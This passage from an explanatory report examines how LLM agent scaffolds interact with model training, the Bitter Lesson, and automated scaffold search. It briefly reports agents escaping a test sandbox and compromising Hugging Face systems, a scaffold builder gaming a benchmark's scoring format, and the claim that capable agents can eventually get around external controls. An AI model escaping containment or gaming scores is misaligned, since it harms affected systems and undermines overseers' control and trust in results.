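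Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold should help a model most in that scaffold, while general capability should help in any scaffold. To separate the two effects, researchers can test the model in scaffolds it has never used, after a short practice period in each. Without the practice, a low score might only mean that the model is unfamiliar with the tools.

Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, without further training, in the scaffolds they had developed for Qwen3.5-9B. The app scaffold had added 21.4 points to the smaller model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% without it and 94.6% with it, a difference of one group of tasks. The spreadsheet scaffold added only one point. GPT-5.6 Sol had not been trained in either scaffold, so the most likely reason it didn't need them is its general capability, although its developer may have trained it on similar habits elsewhere. The chemistry scaffold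 still raised its score by 16 points, from 50% to 66%.

Outsiders can't run the necessary comparisons for most commercial models because they don't have the training data or the intermediate versions of the model. For example, any of the three routes could explain why Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing to finish near its context limit. Removing the context resets was sensible whichever route was responsible.

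How a model acquired the behaviour matters more when judging the old scaffold's value. After training, Qwen3.5-9B did at least as well in a minimal scaffold as it had before in a specialized one, so a developer could safely delete the specialized software. But that software had supplied the guidance behind much of the improvement. A scaffold's effect can remain in the weights after the scaffold is discarded, so a test that finds no remaining gain from using it doesn't measure how much it contributed to the new model.

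## The bitter lesson as an argument against scaffolding

Developers who expect models to keep replacing scaffolds often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the essay as advice to researchers and did not discuss scaffolds. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in a podcast interview, The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, that a framed copy hangs where his team works. He advises treating any scaffolding as technical debt, meaning code that someone will later have to replace.

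### Built-in knowledge against search and learning

Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation, which gives researchers far more computing power in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Without that growth, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Search and learning can use the added computing power. Search explores many possible moves or answers, and learning extracts patterns from data or from the system's own experience.

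The essay gives four examples. In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. In Go, about 20 years later, programs that used search and learned from self-play overtook those built on the game's special features. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep neural networks outperformed hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

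In each case Sutton describes, researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further advances. The breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he grants that Sutton uses many good examples. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarizes Brooks as arguing that search and learning succeeded only because people made clever choices about design and architecture, so none of the examples is pure search and learning. Sutton's own account of vision supports this point. Modern vision networks still use convolution, in which the network checks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. People built this method into the networks, and it has lasted, probably because it is so general.

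### The argument in five steps

Martin (2025), whose research agent went through two redesigns, applies the lesson to software built on language models. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* makes the strongest version of the case. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Scaffolds encode human knowledge of how to do tasks.
2. General methods keep improving as computation grows, and so do the models they produce.
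3. Improved models come to outperform the encoded knowledge.
4. The encoded knowledge then restricts the model.
5. Effort spent on scaffolds is therefore mostly temporary.

Martin's first research agent, whose code fixed in advance how to divide up a report, is a clear example of encoded knowledge (premise 1). The best objection comes from Omar Khattab, who created DSPy, a framework for building software on language models. In his 2025 talk *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, Khattab points out that the world already has eight billion general intelligences (people) and still needs software. People write programs to get reliable, controllable systems, which often means removing discretion in carefully chosen places. For example, a rule can keep private data out of an email without teaching the model how to write emails. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some parts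 of a scaffold.

Recent history supports the claim that general methods keep improving (premise 2). In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) attributes AI progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computation. But Sutton himself, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, says that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models may themselves become an example of the bitter lesson. That would hardly strengthen the case for scaffolds, though, since a system that learned on the job would presumably need even fewer written procedures.

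### A controlled test on machine-learning tasks

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested whether strong models outperform the knowledge in a scaffold (premise 3). Their agents built machine-learning systems for MLE-bench, a benchmark of public competitions from the website Kaggle, where a good enough entry earns a medal. Researchers have built elaborate scaffolds for such work, with search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialized agents.

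The experiment held the model, hardware and time budget fixed and changed the scaffold one step at a time. Letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of writing a whole script in one reply, produced by far the largest gain. The next step added a rule for choosing which earlier solution to work on. The experiment compared four rules: continue from the latest solution, continue from the best so far, balance promising solutions against neglected ones, or start afresh each time. The largest average difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

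Brilliantov and colleagues then removed these rules and let the model work in one session for the full 24 hours, calling this agent Malena. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena earned medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold they tested. Its transcripts show that the model did its own search by building one general solution, reusing the code and repeatedly testing changes, including some unusual techniques. One of the elaborate scaffolds did better on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, by a margin that could be chance.

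This is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little for strong models on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about what happens over time, because the comparison is cross-sectional. Many of the intervals are wide, and the researchers may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals, although they fixed bugs in the rival scaffolds. Malena also cost more to run than one rival, AiScientist, because it re-sent its growing history on every turn. Model charges were $12.12 per run for Malena and $1.95 for AiScientist.

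Rodionov gives the best reason to doubt premise 3. Agents with the same model, task information and tools still perform differently, even though a sufficiently capable model might be expected to construct useful procedures for itself. A small change to a general scaffold, called stop-and-report, raised average scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and the AGI Maze benchmark, but had small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. Rodionov suggests that scaffolds may differ in how well they get the model to use what it has, and in how much computation they use and where.

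### When encoded knowledge becomes a restriction

Martin's agent also illustrates how old knowledge can restrict a newer model (premise 4). Because the first version avoided tool calls, it could not use the growing supply of tools built on the MCP standard, even after models had become good at calling them. *SimpleEvol* (2026), which has language models design problem-solving methods, similarly argues that a simpler framework may let model improvements show up more directly in the results. Freehand's lead over vendor scaffolds on frontier models also fits this argument.

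One addition that Brilliantov and colleagues tested seems to have done real harm. They ran three copies of Malena at once and let them message one another. On 14 competitions, the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3%, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Much of the loss came from choosing the wrong entry to submit, since always submitting the agents' best entry would have given a medal rate of 53.0%.

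But outdated knowledge doesn't always restrict the model. The four search rules produced similar results, and Anthropic reported no measured harm from its old context resets. A rule seems to restrict a model only when the model can't depart from it. A suggested plan uses some tokens, whereas code that enforces the plan prevents the model from using a better one.

Khattab attributes the harm to premature optimization, a programmer's term for tuning code before knowing what it needs to do. His example is a program that computes a square root by manipulating the bits of one machine's number format. On a new machine, that program may be slow or wrong, whereas a program that calls a square root function can use whatever method the machine provides. Prompts often combine a description of the task with low-level tricks that happened to work on one model. On this account, human knowledge is harmful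 when a developer writes it down at too low a level, which is a narrower claim than premise 4.

### Gains that are temporary but worth having

Cherny supports the conclusion (premise 5). He says that scaffolding can improve performance by perhaps 10–20%, but that the next model then wipes out the gain, so a developer can either keep rebuilding or wait and get the improvement without the extra work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says that complex scaffolding will probably add less as models improve, and its researchers chose to train models instead of designing agents.

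Cherny's description better fits a scaffold that has lost its lead than one that has lost its gain. In the earlier comparisons of successive models, most of the gain survived wherever retention could be calculated.

Even a gain that does disappear can be worth paying for. Suppose a scaffold is worth *v* a month while it works, costs *b* to build and *d* to remove, and stops helping after *T* months. It pays for itself if

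*v* × *T* > *b* + *d*

A hypothetical scaffold that costs $20,000 to build and provides $5,000 of value a month breaks even after 4.2 months if removing it costs $1,000, or after six months if removing it costs $10,000. A developer who waits for the next model instead forgoes that monthly value in the meantime.

When a model isn't yet good at a task but may become so, Raykar (2025) advises developers to build what the task needs today and make those parts especially easy to remove. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* judges each part by how long it would take to delete, counting it as an option if that is an hour and a debt if it is a week. Sutton would not object to this as a business decision. He writes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and his complaint is about its long-run effect on research.

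### No timetable

Sutton never says how long the long run is. Computer Go followed the same pattern as chess two decades later, and speech recognition began a gradual change in language processing that took decades. *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* observes that the lesson becomes clear only in hindsight, when one paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete. The lesson therefore doesn't help a developer who has to decide this month whether to write a planning stage.

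People who apply the lesson to scaffolds give timeframes, but these are guesses. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends assuming that a production scaffold will last 90 days. Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now. In the same interview, he suggested that Claude Code might stop needing its plan mode, which tells the model to plan without writing code, in as little as a month. He also admitted that a year earlier he would have expected the terminal interface to last three months, and it was still in use.

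The argument is hard to test without dates, because critics of a scaffold that still helps can always reply that the right model hasn't arrived yet. Sutton is more modest about the lesson than many who cite it. He told Patel that it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

### Scaffolds that add search and computation

Some scaffolds are the kind of method that Sutton says wins out. Majority voting, which still helped o1-preview after the rest of Medprompt had stopped being useful, encodes almost nothing about medicine and just uses more computation on each question. Liu's notes on a lecture by Brown, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, list search, verification and combining several samples among the ways to use computation at answering time, and compare them to the search that gave poker and Go programs large gains. Even Cherny describes giving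 a problem to several agents with fresh context windows as a form of extra computation.

The bitter lesson therefore counts against the parts of a scaffold in which a person has decided how the work should go, not against scaffolds as such. The MLE-bench experiment separates the effect of extra computation from that of hand-written rules fairly well. Results in all of the scaffolds rose quickly for the first few hours, so the extra computation helped, but the model directed its own search at least as well as the hand-written rules did. Sutton writes that the search should be done by "our methods, not by us", which also favors automated scaffold search over writing scaffolds by hand.

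Extra computation also has limits. Three copies of Malena that could not communicate produced a slightly better best entry than one copy did, though the difference could be chance. They were worse at identifying their best entry, so the quality of what they submitted hardly changed.

### What a perfect reasoner would still need

A thought experiment helps show which parts of scaffolding could outlast any improvement in models. Suppose a model always draws the best conclusion its information supports. An online shop asks it to deal with a customer who says the shop charged her twice.

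The model first needs *private information*. It cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the shop took the money twice, so it needs access to current payment records. *Why Enterprises Don't Need Better AI Models. They Need Better Agent Harnesses* similarly argues that a model could not discover, by deliberating for three minutes, that a compliance status changed five seconds ago. The model also needs to know what the shop wants. Khattab considers it one of the safer bets that models won't soon be able to read specifications from a developer's mind.

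It then needs *tools that act on the world*, because deciding that the customer deserves a refund doesn't issue the refund. McAteer compares a model without a scaffold to a brain in a vat. The tools can be crude, however. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a browser agent with about 600 lines of scaffold, most of which the agent can edit. When it found that it had no function for uploading files, it wrote one. A separate program still had to keep the connection to the browser open, and without that connection the agent could not have reached a website, however well it reasoned.

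*Durable records* matter when something fails. If the computer crashes just after the refund goes through, a restarted model won't remember sending it and might reasonably send it again, unless a log outside the model shows the payment. A model that learned continually, as Sutton hopes future systems will, might need fewer notes, but the shop would presumably still want a record its accountants could check.

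*Permissions* are different because they depend on what the shop has decided. If the shop requires a manager to approve refunds above $200, the model isn't allowed to issue a $300 refund on its own, even if it correctly determines that the refund is due. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) argues that capabilities move into the model, while permissions, sandboxes and policies need to be enforced from outside. It opens with a July 2026 incident in which a frontier lab's agents escaped from a test sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The agents were capable enough to escape, so greater capability made the controls more important.

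*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a way around any external control, and that training should make the agent behave well without such controls. But it also recommends giving agents in production as few permissions as possible and blocking everything else by default.

*Outside verification* is partly dispensable. A perfect reasoner would not need a second agent to look for mistakes in its logic. It would still need to hear from the bank whether the transfer arrived, because the bank might have rejected it. The shop also cannot know that the model reasons perfectly, and an independent check gives it a reason to trust the model. Modular's *Agent harnesses* argues more broadly that a better model does not replace control flow, permissions or verification. This is too strong for control flow, because one of its examples is an agent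 that repeats an action without making progress, which a perfect reasoner would never do.

*Limits on spending* also remain. Given the prices, the model could calculate whether another hour of investigation was likely to be worth its cost, but the shop still decides how much it is willing to risk.

The parts of a scaffold therefore do three kinds of job, and better reasoning affects each differently.

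| Job | Examples | Effect of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with thinking | Step-by-step prompts, compulsory plans, rules for what to try next | Can make the part unnecessary |
| Access | Company records, a browser connection, a stored log, a cost meter | The need remains, but simpler tools may do |
| Authority | Approval rules, blocked actions, spending caps | The need remains and may grow |

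Some parts of a scaffold serve more than one purpose. Compaction, for instance, works around the limit on how much the model can read at once, but it also requires judgment about what to keep. In the MLE-bench experiment, the large gain came from access to files and a shell, and the rules for how to search added no detectable improvement. In the experiments on training scaffold behavior into models, procedures also transferred more easily than outside storage and repeated calls.

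No real model reasons perfectly, so help with thinking may stay useful for many model generations. The thought experiment shows what could disappear, but not when.

### Stable interfaces in Managed Agents

Anthropic built its Managed Agents service on the assumption that scaffolds will keep changing. The service runs long tasks for customers and consists of a scaffold, a sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files, and a session, which is a permanent log of everything that has happened. Anthropic keeps the interfaces between these components stable but allows the implementation of each component to change.

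The scaffold sends a sandbox the name of an action and some input, and gets text back. If the sandbox crashes, Claude gets a failed tool call and can retry in a new sandbox. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The scaffold can still shorten Claude's context, but the full history stays in the log, and Claude can go back to any part of it. A separate program fetches credentials from a vault and calls outside services, so the scaffold never handles the credentials.

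The fixed interfaces mostly provide access and authority, while the replaceable scaffold provides most of the help with thinking. Anthropic expects Claude to keep needing stored state and a place to run code, but says it can't predict what context management future models will require. The separation has also brought a benefit unrelated to model ability. The median delay before the first token fell by roughly 60% because a session no longer has to wait for a sandbox it may never use.

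Anthropic compares this design to an operating system. A program that calls read() gets data in the same way from a 1970s disk or a modern solid-state drive, because the interface stayed the same while the hardware changed. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* uses a similar comparison, but with the model as the processor and the scaffold as the operating system. That fits poorly with the prediction that almost all of the scaffold will soon dissolve. Anthropic's version avoids this problem by treating the scaffold as replaceable.

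The comparison still has limits. A file contains the same bytes on any disk, but two models can respond quite differently to the same text from a tool. A stable interface guarantees that a new model will connect to the system, but the developer still has to test whether it works well there. A new model may also take over planning or context management from the scaffold, whereas a new disk never takes over work from the program that reads it.

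Operating-system interfaces have lasted for decades, while Anthropic's are so far only expected to last. OpenAI's Assistants API also had components that seemed general, but it lasted less than three years, even though developers still needed what those components did.

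## Scaffolds written and improved by AI

Anthropic designed its Managed Agents service on the assumption that someone will keep rewriting the scaffold as models change. Since 2023 researchers have built systems in which an AI model does the rewriting, a process called scaffold search. The gains can be large, especially when the starting scaffold is crude. Several teams have moved a discovered scaffold to other models, and it usually kept at least part of its gain. But the papers on four 2026 projects (Meta-Harness, HarnessX, MemoHarness and Evo-Bench) report no tests on the successor of the model used in the search.

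### The search loop

Scaffold search gives a model one of two roles. The *target* solves the tasks, and the *builder* edits the scaffold around it. The same model can fill both roles. From a starting scaffold, the search goes as follows:

1. Run the target in the scaffold on a set of tasks, and save the scores and the traces (the prompts, tool calls and outputs of each run).
2. Give the builder the scaffold's code, the scores and the traces.
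3. Have the builder propose a change, which can be anything from a reworded instruction to a new control loop.
4. Run the changed scaffold on validation tasks, and keep or reject the change.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Score the chosen scaffold on test tasks that the builder has never seen.

The search looks for the scaffold *s* that maximizes the average of score(*m*, *s*) over the tasks, where *m* is the target model. It changes only text and code, while the target's weights, the tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed.

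*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 improved a scaffold that DeepSeek-V4-Flash used to answer questions about business documents. The starting scaffold was about 130 lines of code with three tools. Opus 5 first made the scaffold try each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. It then added code to recover tool calls that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written into its ordinary text, added a "cheat sheet" about tables in the documents, and allowed up to six parallel attempts. In three runs with these models and tasks, Opus 5 raised the score from 34% to about 78% on average.

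The simplest rule for step 4 is to keep a change if the score rises and otherwise go back to the last good version. *AutoResearch*, described in the blog post *Meta-Harness: Automating the Benchmaxing Loop*, applies this rule overnight to a program that trains a small language model. Newer systems also keep the failed versions. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores every earlier scaffold, with its scores and traces, in a folder that the builder can search. The builder usually needs the traces to find out why a scaffold failed. On text classification, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the builder had full access, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw those plus written summaries of the traces.

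### From prompts to whole programs

Early systems of this kind, such as OPRO and DSPy, changed only the prompts. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) used a language model to repeatedly improve a scaffolding program. ADAS then searched over whole agent designs written as code. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept a growing collection of coding agents that modified their own code.

The four projects from 2026 differ mainly in what they do with past attempts. Meta-Harness has almost no fixed procedure. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, builds the scaffolds and decides which old files to read and what to change. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. The researchers think this approach only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

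*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the builder's work into four stages: condensing the traces, planning changes, writing them and criticizing them. Ordinary code then rejects any change that breaks a task an earlier version had solved. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a diagnosis of each past attempt. For each new task, it retrieves similar cases and adjusts the scaffold, without feedback on whether the adjustment worked.

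*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different models improve a scaffold, rather than proposing a search method. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the same minimal scaffold around DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Where the gains are largest

HarnessX reports an average gain of 14.5 percentage points (written as "+14.5%") across 15 combinations of a target and a benchmark. The average score rose from 62.5% to 77.0%, a relative increase of 23%.

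A user would probably gain less than this, because Chen and colleagues measured the gain on the same tasks they used for the search and took the best of up to 15 rounds. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the score peaked at 63.6% in the third round and fell to 50.9% by the fifth.

The paper also reports that gains were largest where baselines were lowest, which is true in places. On ALFWorld, the household chores game, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. But Sonnet started at 83.6%, so it could gain at most 16.4 points. The table also gives the share of failures that each model's new scaffold removed.

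| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6, gain in points | Sonnet 4.6, failures removed | Qwen3.5-9B, gain in points | Qwen3.5-9B, failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 11.2 | 68% | 44.0 | 94% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 16.0 | 40% | 13.0 | 20% |
| GAIA | 9.7 | 37% | 17.1 | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.9 | 46% | 18.2 | 24% |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 5.4 | 52% | 1.1 | 17% |

By this measure, the stronger model gained more on four of the five benchmarks, so a ceiling effect explains some of the pattern in points.

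The quality of the starting scaffold has a clearer effect, and searches improve a good scaffold less than a poor one. Ursekar and colleagues ran the same searches from three starting points. On GAIA, the searches removed an average of 31% of failures when they started from a stub that solved nothing, 16% from a version of the coding agent OpenCode, and 2% from a working research agent. The figures on Terminal-Bench were almost the same (31%, 13% and 2%).

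A large gain over a crude starting scaffold may only mean that the builder has rediscovered ordinary good practice. On the business documents, just installing mini-SWE-agent would have raised the score from 34% to 73%, close to Opus 5's 78%. On GAIA, the best combination of builder and coding tool averaged 45%, while unmodified OpenHands scored 51%.

In Evo-Bench, the best AI scaffold builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the overall score from 29.7% to 46.3%, just below the 47.5% scored by a set of human-designed scaffolds. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the starting scaffold had a command shell but no web search tool. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score on those tasks from 11.7% to 46.5%. No builder gained more than 3.3 points on office work. Huang, Yang and colleagues chose tasks that were sensitive to the scaffold, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller.

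Meta-Harness started from stronger baselines, and its gains varied with their strength. On three classification datasets, its scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best human-designed scaffold. Most of that lead came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where it scored 45% to ACE's 29%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search began from scaffolds that included Terminus-KIRA, which scored 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffold it found scored 76.4%, a difference of one or two tasks.

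### Moving a discovered scaffold

A search could produce a large gain by fitting the scaffold to one model's specific behavior. Running the finished scaffold unchanged on another model tests for this.

| Project | Moved to other models | Moved to other benchmarks | Moved to the target's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Four, in mathematics; all gained | Nine datasets; smaller lead | Not tested |
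| HarnessX | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MemoHarness | Six; all gained | Six; small gains on some | Not tested |
| Evo-Bench | Not tested; new search for each | Not tested | Not tested |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | Two per task; part of the gain kept on three of four tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

The Meta-Harness result in mathematics looks best, but most of the gain that transferred came from access to solved problems, which any of these models could use. The builder wrote a scaffold that finds relevant examples among at least 500,000 solved problems, and the researchers chose the final version by its results with GPT-OSS-20B. On 200 new olympiad problems, the scaffold raised that model's score by 3.0 points and the scores of four other models by about 5.1 points on average. (The paper's average of 4.7 points for "five held-out models" includes GPT-OSS-20B.) A standard keyword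 search over the same collection gave an average gain of 3.4 points across the five models. The builder's scaffold added 1.3 points to that, a difference that could be chance on 200 problems.

MemoHarness produced its scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score on Terminal-Bench rose by 8.4 points. Six other models gained 3.8 to 23.3 points with the same scaffold, an average of 10.0. The test had only 18 tasks, so most of these gains amount to one or two tasks, but it would be surprising if all six models improved by chance. The scaffold's stored cases came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the gains may be due as much to knowledge of Terminal-Bench as to a better way of working.

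Results on other benchmarks fit that reading. The Terminal-Bench scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex's scores by 3.0, 3.0 and 5.9 points on three new benchmarks and left three others almost unchanged. The reported scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 33 and 17, so each gain may be a single extra correct answer. Meta-Harness's classification scaffold also lost much of its lead on new material, beating ACE by 7.7 points on the datasets used in the search and by 2.9 on nine others.

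The largest transfer test had the least favorable result. Ursekar and colleagues took the final scaffolds from 180 searches and ran each with two new models. On three of the four tasks, every scaffold kept only part of its gain. The fourth task, GAIA, is uninformative because its starting scaffold scored zero with every model. Scaffolds with larger gains on the original model tended to keep more.

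Evo-Bench's abstract describes the discovered scaffolds as "highly transferable reasoning structures", but the supporting experiment reran the search after changing the target model. It shows that a builder can find a good scaffold for each of several models. It did not test whether one scaffold works for all of them. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), whose search raised a coding agent from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, also reports strong generalization to other tasks and models.

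All of this evidence comes from transfer between models from different developers or of different sizes. Some of the models tested are newer than the one used in the search, and MemoHarness's tests include an older one, GPT-4.1, but none is the next version of the original target. A successor may have been trained to avoid its predecessor's failures, which are the ones the builder wrote its fixes for, while a model from another developer might still have them. Transfer in these tests could therefore look better than transfer to a successor would.

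It could also look worse, because a successor may share its predecessor's preferred tools and formats. Lee, Nair and colleagues say their scaffolds can be reused with "future, stronger" models, but did not test this. The closest evidence still comes from Rodionov's specialized puzzle scaffold, which gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about the same gain.

### Strong builders and cheap models

A company may choose a small model because it is cheap, then pay once for a strong model to write a scaffold for it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 3,900 questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The models writing the scaffolds, called builders, could see 195 labeled examples. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. With scaffolds from 11 builder configurations, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the baseline.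 The best run used a scaffold by GPT-5.5 and scored 91.2%, close to the 93.9% of a scaffold that people had designed for such questions.

Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the scaffold. Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, while those that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 68.1%. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, increasing its reasoning effort from low to extra high raised the average from 71.1% to 85.6%. Checking the validation examples more often made little difference.

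Much of the gain came from scaffolds answering questions in code instead of passing them to the target model. In BigToM, one of the four question sets, the wording often reveals whether a character saw something change, so a program can work out the answer. In the runs with a record of how each question was answered, code answered about 94% of the BigToM questions. One scaffold written by Opus 4.7 answered essentially all 3,900 questions in code and scored 87.9%.

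A scaffold like that would score 87.9% with any target model, so its gain shrinks by one point for every point that models improve on their own. It adds 39 points to GPT-5.4-mini's score and would add about 12 to that of Gemini-3.5-flash, which scores 76.1% unaided. If a model scored 95% unaided, the scaffold would lower its score by about 7 points.

The results for Gemini-3.5-flash follow this pattern. Five builders wrote new scaffolds for it and raised its average by 11.0 points, to 87.1%. The same builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's average by 26.2 points. BigToM accounted for 96% of Gemini's gain. Gemini was as bad at those questions as GPT-5.4-mini and improved slightly more on them. The scaffolds often lowered its scores on question sets where it was already good, and it fell below its baseline in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set. How much a scaffold helps seems to depend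 more on whether the model has a particular weakness than on how strong it is in general.

Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law", in which the gain rises with the room a model has left to improve (*r* = 0.75). This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures subtract the same baseline score. The gain is the scaffolded score minus the baseline, and the headroom is 100% minus the baseline, so the two would be correlated even if every scaffold produced the same score with every model.

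Scaffold gains in points thus tend to be largest on cheap models, as they also were in Jain's experiment with the web service. A company keeps the gain for as long as it keeps the same model, and a tight budget may give it good reason to do so. But cheap models have successors too. Gemini-3.5-flash, from Google's lighter line of models, scored 76.1% with no scaffold, almost exactly what GPT-5.4-mini averaged with one. If the two cost about the same to run, a GPT-5.4-mini user could have gotten the average scaffold's whole benefit by switching models. No study here tested a scaffold on one small model and then on its next version, so these studies don't show whether gains last longer on cheap models.

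### Overfitting to a model or a benchmark

The run on business documents produced three kinds of change, which should last for different lengths of time. The code that recovers misplaced tool calls makes up for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tendency to misplace them, and is useless with a model that puts them in the right place. The cheat sheet is specific to the benchmark's documents, so it might help any model on that benchmark but none elsewhere. The parallel attempts add computation, so they could help many models on many tasks. A single score for the finished scaffold does not show how much each kind of change contributed.

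Searching also causes overfitting by chance alone. Suppose a builder writes 60 scaffolds that are all equally good, and each validation score has a random error of 3 points. The best of the 60 will look about 7 points better than it is. In 115 of the 162 runs by Ursekar and colleagues that used validation, the final scaffold's test score was lower than the best validation score. Step 6 of the loop therefore needs fresh tasks. HarnessX had none, and Meta-Harness searched and scored on the same 89 tasks in its Terminal-Bench experiment, though its researchers checked the code for leaked answers.

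A builder can also exploit the scoring rule. In one HarnessX search on GAIA, a new tool raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the newly solved tasks were real successes, but some passed because the tool exploited regularities in the format that the scoring program accepted. The system detected this in the traces one round later and restricted the tool.

Some overfitting builds up slowly. In a set of customer service tasks, HarnessX's builder responded to failures by adding one reminder after another to the instructions. The score reached 100% in the fourth round. Then the reminders began to conflict, and the sixth lowered the score from 94.7% to 80.7%. The rule against breaking solved tasks didn't prevent this because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, so it didn't catch tasks that were becoming less reliable. The builder recovered two rounds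 later by replacing all the reminders. People who add a line to their scaffold for every mistake could run into the same problem.

Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark catches only some of this. In the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, the best validation score was on average 2.1 points above the score on the full set, so what the scaffolds had learned evidently applied across those question sets. But a program that relies on how BigToM words its questions would pass this check and still fail in a real conversation.

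### Rebuilding for each model

The counterargument is that a scaffold's lifetime matters less if replacing it is cheap. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* gives the rapid arrival of new models as a reason to automate scaffold building. In the earlier break-even formula, automated search lowers the cost of building a scaffold, so the scaffold can recover that cost before the next model arrives.

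The available cost figures support this for some uses. In Evo-Bench, the builder's fees ranged from less than $1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to more than $500 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 came within three points of the best score for less than $40. These figures leave out the cost of running the target on the tasks, which can be large. One HarnessX search on GAIA used 107.8 million tokens, including those used by the target. The resulting scaffold saved about 83,000 tokens per task, so the savings would equal the tokens used in the search after about 1,300 tasks, or 13 days at 100 tasks a day. This estimate treats all tokens as equally expensive, although the builder's and target's tokens are priced differently. On ALFWorld, the new scaffold used about 60% more tokens per task, and its only benefit was better accuracy.

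Evo-Bench's repeated searches are the best evidence that rebuilding works. Two builders each wrote scaffolds for three targets, and all six searches raised the overall score, by 4.7 to 15.3 points. Search also benefits from new models. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases each of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models as builders, from November 2025 to July 2026, and the later releases generally found larger gains.

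However, rebuilding a scaffold requires a set of realistic tasks and a reliable way to score them, which many companies don't have. It can also raise the average score while making the agent worse at some tasks. When Qwen3.7-Max rebuilt the scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0% to 42.7%, but the score on general assistant tasks fell from 73.4% to 46.9%. A company that used the agent mainly for such tasks would have been better off with the minimal scaffold.

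The more serious limit is that rebuilding a scaffold may bring little further improvement. If a company already has a good scaffold, the results from different starting points suggest that a search will remove only a few percent of the remaining failures. If it starts again from a minimal scaffold, the gain will look large, but much of it will repeat improvements that the previous search had already found. Finding out whether repeated searches add up to more than this would require studying the whole cycle of rebuilding rather than any one scaffold.

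The search system is itself a scaffold around the builder, so the same doubts apply to it. Chen and colleagues replaced HarnessX's four stages with a single agent that used the same model and supporting software. The single agent scored 86.4% on GAIA, compared with 87.4% for the four stages, a difference well within chance, but it used 14% more tokens. Lee, Nair and colleagues kept Meta-Harness's procedure minimal so that it would improve as coding agents did. If they are right, the tasks, the scoring rule and the record of past attempts are the parts of scaffold search most likely to remain useful, since a better builder still needs them.

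## What fast scaffold improvement adds up to

An automated search can rebuild a scaffold overnight, while a new model takes months to train. Whether these quick improvements add up to runaway self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one easier, depends on how much of them survives each new model and on whether they help anyone build that model sooner.

### Shallow and deep loops

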